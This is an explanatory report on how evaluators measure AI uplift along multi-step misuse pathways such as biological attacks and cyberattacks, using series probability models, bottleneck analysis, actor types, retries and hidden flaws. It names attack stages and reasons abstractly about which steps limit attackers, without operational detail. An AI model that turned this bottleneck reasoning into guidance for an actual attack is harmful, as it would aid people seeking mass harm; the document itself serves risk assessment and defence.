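# Evaluating AI uplift on multi-step misuse pathways: each step or the whole pathway

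## Multi-step misuse pathways and the meaning of uplift

A misuse pathway is the sequence of steps that an actor (a person, group or state) must complete to cause a given harm, such as making and releasing a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network and stealing its data. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test whether AI systems make such pathways easier to complete. Some tests examine one step at a time. Others follow the same person or AI agent (a system that acts through software tools rather than only answering questions) from the first step to the last. The two approaches can give very different impressions of the same system, so a reader who mistakes one kind of result for the other will misjudge the danger, sometimes badly.

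### Pathways and their steps

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the creation of a biological threat into ideation, design, acquisition (of materials and equipment), build (producing the agent), release and amplification. Amplification means trying to increase the social effect of an attack, for instance through an online manipulation campaign. An attack can do its physical harm without amplification, so an evaluator who wants only the steps an actor cannot skip would leave it out.

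*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides the same pathway differently. It also lists six steps, but it starts earlier, with forming the intent to do harm, and treats testing the pathogen as a separate step. The paper acknowledges that real scenarios may not include every step.

Computer security has a more settled scheme. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a seven-stage chain developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponization (preparing a tool), delivery (getting the tool to the target), exploitation (using it to break in), installation (securing a foothold), command and control (directing the tool remotely), and actions on objectives (doing what the attack was for).

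A step, in either field, is one required stage with its own test of success. Its difficulty has to be stated for people who have completed every earlier step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models cyberattacks this way. Each phase has a probability of success given that all earlier phases succeeded, and the attack works only if every phase does.

### Uplift and its baseline

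Uplift is the change in an actor's success that AI assistance causes, measured against a baseline of what the same actor achieves without the AI system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* likewise compares AI with existing tools such as internet search. Without that comparison, a test measures only what the model knows. A chatbot that answers every question about a step correctly adds little for someone who could have found the same answers with a search engine in an afternoon.

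Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticizes the inconsistency: the research organization RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK institute reserves the word for harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for how much one model version improves on another. The paper also notes that "uplift" implies a gain, whereas the effect of a treatment in a trial can be positive, zero or negative. For misuse, it makes sense to allow uplift to be negative, since an assistant that confidently misdirects a novice lowers that novice's chance of success.

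The usual baseline is internet access without AI, which has become hard to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that much online text is AI-generated. Members of a control group can also use a commercial chatbot at home, or get information from a participant who has one. If this AI help is useful, it improves the control group's performance and makes the measured uplift too small.

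The choice of baseline depends on what the comparison is for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which refers to "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". If those tools include last year's freely downloadable models, the baseline rises with every release, and a new model can show modest uplift over a predecessor that was itself a large improvement on a search engine. A baseline with no generative AI would count both improvements. Either baseline is defensible, but the two results measure different things and should not be compared directly. The developer's framework also leaves open how much uplift counts as material.

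### Whose success, and who does the work

The same model can help some actors much more than others. Novices lack nearly everything they need, so AI can supply a lot, but they may be unable to ask good questions, notice wrong answers or carry out correct ones by hand. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university training in biology may for this reason gain more than complete beginners. Specialists already have the foundations, and AI gives them speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Organized groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into working capacity, which lone actors often cannot do. Insiders are a separate case because they can get past the checks that stop outsiders.

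States and groups with similar resources may see less relative uplift because their baseline is already high, as Chan and colleagues argue, but even a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a pathway from 0.1% to 1%, and a state laboratory's from 60% to 75%. The novice's chance grows tenfold but gains less than one percentage point, while the laboratory's grows by a quarter and gains fifteen points. Uplift figures therefore mean little unless they are reported for a specific type of actor. The number of actors of each type also matters, since a small gain across very many novices can add up.

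It matters just as much whether AI assists a person or does the work itself. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift experiment include three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Comparing the first and third measures the uplift. The second shows whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the model's output.

A person using a model can also do worse than the model alone, by asking it the wrong things or ignoring its advice. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes agents completing hacking challenges that most people had failed even with a chatbot's help. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concludes from its investigation of misuse that an attacker's apparent skill is a poor guide to the threat, because AI can now carry out technical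 parts of an attack for people who could not do them. In biology, the physical steps still need a trained person or an automated laboratory, so a test of AI alone covers less of the pathway than it does in hacking.

### Ratio and difference

Evaluators commonly compare the success rate with AI to the baseline rate in two ways. Dividing the AI rate by the baseline rate gives the uplift ratio, which trials report as a risk ratio. Subtracting the baseline rate from the AI rate gives a difference in percentage points.

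Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift because it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare results across tasks scored in different ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a ratio, called "efficacy uplift", to the attack as a whole. Work that aims to estimate harm tends to use subtraction instead. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) subtracts the risk before an AI assistant is deployed from the risk after it is deployed with safeguards. Anterola and colleagues do the same with expected damage from cyberattacks.

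Ratios from different tasks may not be comparable. If a participant's plan scores four out of ten without AI and eight with it, the score has doubled, but the chance of carrying out the plan may not have. Only a ratio of success probabilities can be used directly in a calculation about a pathway.

Ratios also fail when nobody succeeds at baseline, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made an incapable actor capable. This is right in principle but risky in a small trial. If none of 20 people in a control group succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so the infinite ratio may only reflect the group's small size.

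Suppose a pathway has three steps, and that actors who reach each step complete it with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Then 4% of attempts succeed (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1). If an AI system raises the second probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves the other two unchanged, 7.2% of attempts succeed.

| | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 80% | 80% | 1.0 | 0 points |
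| Second step | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 40 points |
| Third step | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 0 points |
| Whole pathway | 4% | 7.2% | 1.8 | 3.2 points |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 actors without AI, 800 complete the first step of a pathway, 400 of those complete the second, and 40 of those complete the third. With AI, 720 complete the second step, but the third step, the bottleneck, still stops nine in ten of them, so 72 finish. The success rates of the second step and of the whole pathway both rise by a factor of 1.8, because the other two steps are unchanged and cancel out of the ratio. The gain in percentage points is much smaller for the pathway than for the step. The second step's success rate rises by 40 points, from 50% to 90%, but the pathway's rises by only 3.2 points, from 4% to 7.2%, because the chance of completing both of the other steps is 8% (0.8 × 0.1).

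A developer could truthfully report the same model's uplift as 40 points on the second step or 3.2 points on the whole pathway. The ratios for the step and the pathway can also differ, though they match here because AI changed only one step and the extra people who reach the third step do as well there as the others. If AI also raised the success rate on the first step to 0.9, the pathway ratio would be just over 2, but a test of the second step alone would still show 1.8.

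AI can change the number of attempts as well as the chance that each one succeeds. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more actors launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. If AI also doubled the number of attempts in the example from 1,000 to 2,000, successes would rise from 40 to 144. That is 3.6 times as many, though the uplift ratio per attempt would still be 1.8.

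### Testing a step, testing the whole, and the forms between

Per-step evaluation measures success or uplift on each step separately. The test-taker starts each step with what a successful earlier step would have produced, so failure at the first step cannot hide ability at the third. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes uplift studies of roughly this kind, in which one group has an AI model, another has only web search, and both attempt specific steps of a protocol. A per-step test may also involve no human participants and check only whether a model knows what a step requires or can perform it.

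End-to-end evaluation measures whether the same person or agent can complete the whole pathway, using its own results from each step in the next. An error at the second step carries over, perhaps unnoticed, and can cause a failure at the fourth. The main result is the completion rate, the share of attempts that finish the pathway. Because no responsible evaluator would let anyone complete a real biological attack, end-to-end tests in biology use proxy tasks, which are safe but resemble the dangerous ones.

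There are several compromises between these two. An evaluator can run the whole pathway and score milestones, defined points of partial progress that count even when the attempt later fails. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for this approach, with several well-defined measurements along a protocol instead of a single judgment of success or failure. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports both completion of entire attack chains and uplift on the early questions within them. Milestones take little extra work to add to a run that is already planned, but few people reach the late ones, so there is less data on the hardest parts of the pathway.

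Another compromise is to test two or three neighbouring steps as a block, which captures the handovers between those steps but misses the ones at the edges of the block. Participants may also write a plan for the whole pathway, which experts then grade. They do not carry out any of the steps and may be unable to do what they describe, so this tests knowledge and planning, even if the plan is complete.

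Developers and regulators can draw different conclusions from per-step and end-to-end results. Per-step results show where a model helps, and therefore which kinds of request call for refusals or monitoring. They can also detect a change in a model while completion of the whole pathway is still too rare to measure. But they do not show on their own how many more attempts would succeed. End-to-end results measure that directly, so they can help show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold (the level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards) when the threshold concerns completing an attack. However, end-to-end tests can easily miss a real effect. With a hundred people in each group, the pathway in the example would yield about four completions without AI and seven with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A test of the second step with groups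 of the same size would show the effect clearly.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a template for sound claims about such results, which requires the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period of the study. The claim "Among novices given a correct starting point, a month's access to this model raised completion of the second step from 50% to 90%, compared with web search" lacks only a margin of error. "This model makes novices 40 points more likely to succeed in an attack" does not meet the template, even though the 40 points come from the same experiment.

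## Modelling a pathway in which every step must succeed

The three-step example found the success rate of a pathway by multiplying the success rates of its steps. Reliability engineers, who estimate how likely machines are to fail, call this a series model: the whole works only if every part works, as in an old string of Christmas lights where one dead bulb darkens the rest. For a misuse pathway with n steps,

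P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here P is the probability that an attempt completes the whole pathway. Each p is the conditional probability that an actor completes that step, given that they have completed all the earlier ones.

### Why the probabilities multiply

Multiplying conditional probabilities does not require the steps to be independent, because the chain rule of probability holds for any sequence of events. This matters because misuse steps are not independent, since a person who is good at one laboratory task is usually good at others. In the three-step example, 800 of 1,000 people completed the first step and 400 of those completed the second, so 0.8 × 0.5 gives the right share whether or not the 800 were unusually skilled. The product is wrong if an evaluator replaces 0.5 with another number, such as the rate at which all 1,000 people would have completed the second step from a prepared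 starting point. That rate can be much lower when skill carries over between steps.

Each probability also depends on the kind of actor and their budget. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Matthew Walsh of Johns Hopkins University compares an actor with and without a chatbot on a single step, assuming that the actor has a limited and fixed amount of time. An actor with a year and money for repeated attempts will do better at most steps than the same actor with a month. A pathway probability that combines a one-month figure for one step with a one-year figure for another therefore doesn't apply to any single actor.

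The US Department of Homeland Security applied the same arithmetic to bioterrorism in its 2006 assessment of biological threats, which it built as an event tree, a branching diagram of what might happen in an attack. In *Review of BTRA Modeling*, Washburn (2007) describes reading the tree by starting at the root and picking a branch at random at each node, using the probabilities attached to the branches there. The probability of a complete route is the product of the probabilities along it. According to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body that reviewed the work, the department then multiplied the probability of each scenario by its consequences to calculate its risk. In the series model, a misuse pathway is the route through such a tree on which the actor succeeds at every node.

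### What follows from the product

No probability exceeds 1, so adding a step cannot increase the product, and P cannot be larger than the smallest p. If 5% of the actors who reach the hardest step complete it, at most 5% of attempts can succeed, however easy the other steps are. An evaluator with good data on one hard step and none on the others can still set an upper limit on P.

The pathway's true success rate is often far below that limit. If each step has an 80% chance of success, a five-step pathway succeeds 33% of the time and a ten-step pathway 11%.

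Uplift ratios multiply too. If q stands for a conditional success probability with AI, and Q for the pathway's success probability with AI, then

Q/P = (q₁/p₁) × (q₂/p₂) × … × (qₙ/pₙ)

Modest gains compound under this formula. An AI system that raises success by a fifth at each of five steps, say from 50% to 60%, raises success on the whole pathway by a factor of about 2.5 (1.2 multiplied by itself five times). A trial with 50 people in each group would probably miss a change from 50% to 60%, so five separate trials could each show no significant effect even though the system more than doubles the number of completed attacks. Losses compound too. An assistant that doubles success at planning but halves it at building, because it gives confident bad advice about practical work, leaves success on the whole pathway unchanged.

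Because no success probability can exceed 1, help at step i can multiply P by at most 1/pᵢ, and it reaches that limit only if the step becomes certain to succeed. If 90% of actors already complete a step, help at that step can multiply P by at most about 1.11, however capable the AI system is, compared with up to 20 for a step that 5% complete.

### A pathway with one very hard step

A hypothetical pathway has five steps with conditional success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.05. Their product is 0.0108, so about 1.08% of attempts succeed.

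| Step | Success at this step | Pathway gain from one more percentage point here | Pathway success if this step becomes certain | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.012 points | 1.20% | 1.11 |
| Second | 80% | 0.014 points | 1.35% | 1.25 |
| Third | 60% | 0.018 points | 1.80% | 1.67 |
| Fourth | 50% | 0.022 points | 2.16% | 2 |
| Fifth | 5% | 0.216 points | 21.6% | 20 |

The middle column gives each step's Birnbaum importance, an engineering measure of the rate at which the reliability of the whole changes as the reliability of one part changes. In a series model it equals P/pᵢ, the product of the other steps' probabilities. The hardest step always has the highest Birnbaum importance because it has the smallest pᵢ. Here, adding a percentage point to the fifth step's probability raises the whole pathway's probability of success 18 times as much as adding a point to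 the first step's.

Help with the first four steps also matters, because equal proportional gains raise P equally at any step. Raising the first step by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, takes the pathway from 1.08% to 1.19%, and so does raising the fifth step by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%. Raising the fourth step from 50% to 100% doubles P, as does raising the fifth from 5% to 10%. The hardest step matters most because it has the most room to improve. The fifth step's probability can double more than four times before it reaches 100%, while the fourth's can double only once.

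Suppose an AI system made the first four steps certain to succeed and gave no help with the fifth. The pathway's chance of success would rise to 5%, or 4.6 times the baseline. A system that made only the fifth step certain would raise it to 21.6%, or 20 times the baseline. The second system is much more dangerous, but a developer could not dismiss the first on the ground that it "does not help with the hard part".

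The arithmetic favours defenders. A safeguard that halves the probability of success at any step halves it for the whole pathway. This reduction has no limit like the 1/pᵢ ceiling on uplift, because a probability can keep falling towards zero. A defender can therefore work on whichever step is easiest to obstruct, even if most attackers currently have little trouble with it.

Which step is hardest depends partly on how the evaluator divides the pathway. Splitting the fifth step into five equal parts would give each part a success probability of about 55%, so the fourth step, at 50%, would become the bottleneck. The attack would be the same, and P would still be 1.08%. A ranking of steps is therefore meaningful only for a stated division, and two evaluators who divide the pathway differently can name different bottlenecks even if they agree about the attack itself.

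### If only the hardest step counted

Some arguments about misuse rest, usually without announcing it, on a stricter model in which a pathway is exactly as hard as its hardest step:

P = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

In the five-step example, this minimum model puts baseline success at 5% instead of 1.08%. Perfecting the first four steps leaves it at 5%, while perfecting only the fifth raises it to 50%, the limit set by the fourth step.

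The minimum model is right for a population in which a single ability determines success at every step and luck plays no part. Anyone who can complete the hardest step can complete all the others, so the share of actors who finish the pathway equals the share who can complete the hardest step. The chain rule still holds, but the five figures now have to be success rates for all actors, including those who would have failed earlier. Among actors who have completed the previous steps, the rates are 90%, 89%, 75%, 83% and 10%, and their product is 5%. If AI gets every actor through the first four steps, many less able actors reach the fifth, and the success rate there drops from 10% to 5%. The extra arrivals exactly offset the lower rate, so 5% of actors still finish.

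Success in real attempts depends on both skill and luck, so if the five figures are success rates for everyone, the overall success rate is probably between 1.08% and 5%. The difference between the two models matters most for AI systems that help with knowledge but not with hands-on work. Under the minimum model, an evaluator who finds no uplift at the bottleneck can stop testing. Under the series model, AI help with the other steps could still raise the overall success rate by a factor of up to 4.6. To justify stopping at the bottleneck, an evaluator needs evidence that nearly everyone whom AI would get through the earlier steps would still fail there.

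### How the bottleneck moves

Once the hardest step becomes easier, a different step becomes the hardest. If the success rate of the fifth step in the example rises from 5% to 60%, pathway success rises to 13% and the fourth step, at 50%, is now the hardest. Raising the fourth step by ten percentage points would then add 2.6 points to pathway success, compared with 2.2 for the same increase at the fifth.

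The change also makes improvements at every other step matter more. Before it, perfecting the fourth step would have raised the pathway's chance of success from 1.08% to 2.16%. Afterwards, the same improvement raises it from 13% to 26%. Both improvements double the chance of success, but the second adds 12 times as many successful attacks. An AI system that helps only with the fourth step has therefore become more dangerous without changing. The developer who tested the system and found its effect on the pathway negligible may have had nothing to do with whatever made the fifth step easier, such as a newer model, a commercial service or cheaper equipment.

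For the same reason, percentage-point gains from separate tests cannot simply be added together. In the original example, perfecting the first four steps adds 3.9 points and perfecting the fifth adds 20.5, which sum to 24.4. Perfecting all five makes success certain, a gain of 98.9 points. Evaluators who assess two AI tools one at a time, each against a baseline without the other, can badly underestimate what an actor could do with both.

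### More than one way through a step

Actors may have several ways to complete a step. If one route succeeds with probability a and another with probability b, and the actor can try both, the step succeeds unless both routes fail:

p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the actor in the example finds a second route through the fifth step with a 30% chance of success, alongside the old one at 5%. The step's success probability becomes 33.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.7), and the pathway's becomes 7.2%. Doubling the old route's chance of success to 10% would now raise the step's probability only to 37%, a factor of 1.1, compared with 2 when it was the only route. A safeguard that closed the old route would also have little effect, since the step would still succeed 30% of the time.

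The formula assumes that the two routes fail independently. If both require the same missing skill, having two routes raises the chance of success little above that of the better one. An actor with time for only one attempt also has only the better route's chance of success. A step is better defined by the result it must produce than by one method of producing it. A test of a single method can show that AI helps a great deal with a route nobody needs, or miss the route that makes the step easy.

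### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

So far each p has been a fixed number. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) let p vary with the actor. They asked whether the greater danger of a deliberate biological attack comes from the large number of people with few resources or from the handful of actors with extensive resources. They model the path from an actor's intent to a biological event as a chain of N steps, all of which the actor must complete.

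The model has two main assumptions. The first concerns success at a single step, which follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped, curve as the actor's power increases: close to zero for weak actors, close to one for strong actors, and climbing in between. Such a curve can take the form

p(x) = ½ [1 + tanh(g(x − x₀))]

where x is the actor's power and x₀ the difficulty of the step, the power at which success is an even chance. The number g sets how sharply success rises around that point, and tanh is a standard function that runs from −1 to 1. The second assumption is that power follows a power law, a distribution in which weak actors are extremely common and strong ones very rare.

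Sandberg and Nelson treat the steps as independent for an actor of a given power. If the steps are also equally hard, that actor completes a chain of N steps with probability p(x)^N. Multiplying this probability by the number of actors at that level of power who try gives the expected number of successful attacks from that level. Weak actors are more numerous but succeed less often, so which group is expected to carry out more successful attacks depends on the number of steps. For an actor well below the difficulty x₀, the chance of finishing the chain is roughly e^(−2gN(x₀ − x)), which shrinks exponentially as N grows. Each added step reduces the chance only slightly for a strong actor, whose p(x) is close to 1.

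In a simplified version with invented numbers, each tenfold increase in power makes actors a hundred times rarer, and every actor tries once.

| Type of actor | Number | Success per step | Successes, 2 steps | Successes, 5 steps | Successes, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Middling | 10,000 | 50% | 2,500 | 313 | 39 |
| Strong | 100 | 95% | 90 | 77 | 66 |

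Weak actors cause about four-fifths of the successful attacks when there are two steps, but the hundred strong actors cause most of them when there are eight. The full model gives similar results. *Who Should We Fear More* concludes that if an attack occurred, the expected perpetrator would be highly powered, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source.

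Removing a step therefore changes which actors are dangerous as well as the total danger. AI assistance can have the same effect without removing a step. If it raised the weak actors' success rate from 10% to 30% at each of the five steps in the table, their expected successes would rise from 10 to 2,430, far more than the other two types achieve without AI. If it gave them the same help with only three of the steps, they would have 270 expected successes. Trials that recruit only experienced biologists cannot detect this kind of change.

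Sandberg and Nelson find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on actors. Because the curve is S-shaped, an actor strong enough to have a fair chance at the hardest step is near the top of the curve for the easy ones, where success is almost certain and further help adds almost nothing. The sharper the curve, the closer the population comes to the high-jump case in which the minimum model is exact. With a shallow curve, even strong actors often fail at easier steps, so help with those steps still matters.

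### A reply: one step far harder than the rest

Montague, in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, accepts the idea of a risk chain but argues that one step is vastly harder than the others. He argues that an engineered agent capable of causing a global catastrophe must spread by itself over large areas, be new to defenders, and be developed through repeated rounds of design, building and testing, like any other technology. Whether an agent spreads depends mostly on the environment it enters, which laboratories deliberately exclude, so a developer would have to test spread under realistic conditions. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

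Montague also argues that if an agent spreads less well, the attacker must make up the difference by dispersing it, so effort saved at one step is needed at the next. In his view, AI helps little because the attacker lacks data about the world, which reasoning cannot supply. He concludes that only highly resourced actors who intend harm could produce such an agent, and that governments should look for the large research programmes this would take and worry less about controlling most people's access.

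Montague presents this as an answer to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says showed that weak actors together make up most of the danger. Their abstract gives nearly the opposite as the main result and limits the danger from weak actors to short chains. The two papers are closer on the central point than Montague suggests, since both treat the hardest step as the main limit when the steps differ in difficulty.

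His enormous ratios are judgments about difficulty, made in what he calls "the absence of empirical data", and not success probabilities. If they are even roughly right, though, a large proportional gain need not be alarming. An AI system that multiplied a one-in-a-million chance of success by 4.6 would still leave it below one in 200,000. This conclusion applies to new agents with global reach. It applies much less to attacks with known pathogens, the subject of many AI evaluations, because the attacker does not have to discover whether the agent spreads.

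### Putting AI into the chain

Walsh adapted the risk chain to ask what AI changes. He describes each scenario by what happens, how probable it is and how bad the consequences are, then pairs it with a copy in which the actor also has AI. The probability of a scenario is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The January 2024 version of *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* has six steps and no calculation, because Walsh judged that the necessary data did not exist. By June he had reduced the chain to five steps (ideation, acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery) and found some numbers to put into it.

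The numbers came from a study in which OpenAI gave 100 participants five written tasks, roughly one for each step. All of them had the internet, and half also had a chatbot. Biosecurity experts scored the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 10. Walsh treated these scores as stand-ins for the probability of success at each step. He drew a value for every step from the score distributions and multiplied the values together, repeating this 10,000 times. The average product was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. Assuming that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, a figure he chose for simplicity, he calculated 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

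OpenAI's researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. Walsh's calculation turns the same data into a 3.4-fold increase because it multiplies across five steps, and a ratio of about 1.28 at each step produces 3.4 overall. The two averages correspond to typical scores of about 3.5 and 4.4 out of ten, less than one point apart. That gap could be chance, in which case the multiplication has magnified noise, or it could just as well be a real effect too small to detect with 50 people per group. The calculation cannot distinguish the two, and reporting 1,200 additional deaths without a range of uncertainty makes the result look much more certain than it is.

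The scores are also poor substitutes for probabilities, since a plan that scores twice as well is not necessarily twice as likely to work. Walsh acknowledges that developing a plan and carrying it out are different abilities, but multiplying the result by deaths treats every good plan as a completed attack. He calls the scenarios theoretical and warns that the number of assumptions may limit the framework's use for quantitative assessment. The calculation demonstrates a method, and its death figures should not be quoted as estimates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, extends the idea with separate estimates for actors with different levels of training.

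A chatbot can help some actors at a step and mislead others, and the change in the step's success rate shows only the net effect. Walsh imagines the same actor attempting a step with and without a chatbot, which gives four possible pairs of outcomes. Only the two pairs in which the outcomes differ affect the success rate. If the chatbot turns failure into success for 15% of actors and success into failure for 5%, the rate rises by ten percentage points. A trial that compares two separate groups can measure that rise but cannot show that the chatbot misled 5% of actors.

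AI tools for biological design are harder to model as part of the chain than chatbots are. They might reduce the number of rounds of design and testing an actor needs, but Walsh found too little published evidence to say by how much. In one case he discusses, a machine-learning method improved on a traditional method nearly 29-fold. A 29-fold better product does not imply a 29-fold better chance of completing a step. Developing the method also took the team more than 12 months, and they did not check what further rounds of the traditional method would have achieved in that time. On a second, very similar task, the approach that had done best came last and did not beat the traditional method.

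The consequences may also change. A more dangerous agent may be harder to obtain, so choosing one may lower the probability of success at that step while raising the harm if the attack succeeds. More severe disease may also provoke a stronger public-health response, which could reduce the harm. Walsh holds the consequences constant so that the two scenarios differ only in probability. This simplifies the comparison but leaves out any effect AI might have on the choice of weapon.

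Alongside the calculation, Walsh rates each step for an unskilled actor by the time, money, knowledge, resources and safeguards involved. He gives ideation a high relative chance of success, delivery a medium one, and acquisition, production and weaponization low ones. He concludes that AI's effects on the three low-rated steps may be more important to understand than its effect on ideation. Walsh says the ratings are his own judgment, and his January version instead picked out creating, testing and dispersing the pathogen. Still, his reasoning agrees with the series model. An evaluator who can test only some steps should begin where success is rare, because a step that nearly everyone completes leaves almost no room for uplift.

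## Where the series model misestimates success

The series model needs conditional success rates, which evaluators rarely have. More often, they recruit a separate group for each step, give everyone a sound starting point and allow one attempt. The resulting errors can make a pathway look much harder or much easier than it is, and an estimate that understates the chance of success can still overstate uplift.

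### When the same actors succeed at everything

Suppose half the actors in a population succeed at each of five steps with probability 0.9, and the other half with probability 0.1. Testing each step separately would give an average success rate of 50% per step, and multiplying these averages gives an estimate of 3.1% for the whole pathway. But the able half complete all five steps 59% of the time and the weak half almost never do, so the true rate is 29.5%, more than nine times the estimate.

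| Step | Actors left out of 1,000, from the averages | Actors left out of 1,000, in fact | Success rate among those who reach the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Second | 250 | 410 | 82% |
| Third | 125 | 365 | 89% |
| Fourth | 63 | 328 | 90% |
| Fifth | 31 | 295 | 90% |

Most of the weak actors fail the first step, so nine in ten actors who reach the second step belong to the able half.

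Multiplying the average success rates for each step underestimates overall success when the same qualities help at every step, and overestimates it when actors who are strong at one step tend to be weak at another. Suppose half the actors succeed at laboratory work 90% of the time and at logistics 10% of the time, and the other half have the opposite strengths. Multiplying the averages gives a 25% success rate for the two steps together, but the true rate is 9%. A team with both kinds of people would succeed 81% of the time, so evaluators would learn little about groups from testing individuals in this case.

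Multiplying the average success rates at each step can greatly underestimate how often a population succeeds and greatly overestimate how much AI helps. Suppose AI raises the weak half of the first population from 10% to 50% at every step and does nothing for the able half. The average at each step rises from 50% to 70%, and the product rises from 3.1% to 16.8%, an apparent uplift ratio of 5.4. The true success rate rises only from 29.5% to 31.1%, a ratio of 1.05, because actors with a 50% chance at each of five steps complete all five only 3% of the time.

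Using the correct formula does not prevent this mistake. Anterola and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities, but they acknowledge that they neglect correlation between stages and apply the same probabilities to every type of actor. Their figures are their own illustrative estimates. Anyone who makes such estimates by picturing an average attacker at every stage will set the later probabilities too low.

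To detect correlation between steps, an evaluator can have the same people attempt two or more steps, each from a prepared starting point, and compare the share who pass all of them with the product of the separate pass rates. This does not require an end-to-end run. A correction that takes less work is to multiply the rates separately for novices, trained people and specialists, then average the three results, weighted by the number of actors of each type. This correction is only partial because people within each group still differ.

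### Trying again

A step with a low success rate is a weaker barrier when an actor can retry it. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an actor who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). In the earlier five-step pathway, whose last step had a 5% success rate, 20 tries at that step would raise the chance of completing the whole pathway from 1.08% to 13.9%.

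Repeated attempts may not be independent. If every actor has an independent 5% chance on each attempt, about 64% will succeed within 20 attempts. But a 5% success rate could also mean that one actor in 20 always succeeds and the other 19 never do, and then the rate after 20 attempts would still be 5%. A trial that gives each participant one attempt cannot distinguish these cases, so the rate after 20 attempts could be anywhere from 5% to 64%, or higher if people learn from their failures.

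Attempts also cost money and time, and they can expose the actor. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure leads to the actor's capture with probability d, then an actor with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds with probability

s / [s + d(1 − s)]

If each attempt at a step has a 5% chance of success, a 10% chance of capture after each failure limits the chance of eventual success to 34%, and a 20% chance of capture limits it to 21%. Detection that seems weak on any single attempt can therefore greatly reduce the chance of completing a hard step.

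The US Department of Homeland Security's 2006 bioterrorism assessment allowed for further attacks after a first success but miscalculated how many to expect. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of its 2008 review, worked through a case in which each further attack evades interdiction with probability 0.9. The expected number of attacks is 10, but the department's formula gave 1.25, and a replacement in later briefing materials gave 91. The Council also rejected the assumption that the odds stay the same from one attack to the next, since defenders would respond to any attack they detected.

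Throughput uplift can also raise a single actor's chance of completing a step. If an assistant halves the time an attempt at the 5% step takes, an actor who had time for five tries now has time for ten, and the chance of at least one success rises from 23% to 40%. A test that scores single attempts would show no uplift. Repetition also reduces the relative benefit of some kinds of help. Doubling the success rate of each attempt from 5% to 10% raises the chance of success over 20 attempts from 64% to 88%, which is only a 1.4-fold increase. Evaluators can measure both effects by letting participants repeat a step within a realistic budget and recording when each success came and what it cost.

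### Flaws that surface later

The test for a step checks only some features of the result, so a flawed result can pass. For example, a laboratory product can be the right substance but too impure for the next step, or an intrusion can gain access to a network but leave traces that later lead defenders to shut it out. In a per-step evaluation, these flaws don't affect later steps, because the next group starts with something the evaluators prepared. Multiplying the per-step success rates then overestimates success on the whole pathway.

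Suppose 80% of actors pass the test for one step, and 50% of people who receive sound material pass the next. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated success rate of 40%. But if a quarter of the results that pass the first test have a hidden flaw that makes the second step impossible, only 60% of actors have something usable and only 30% finish. Small flaw rates compound on long pathways. If one passing result in ten is fatally flawed at each of the nine handovers in a ten-step pathway, the actual success rate is only 39% of the estimate.

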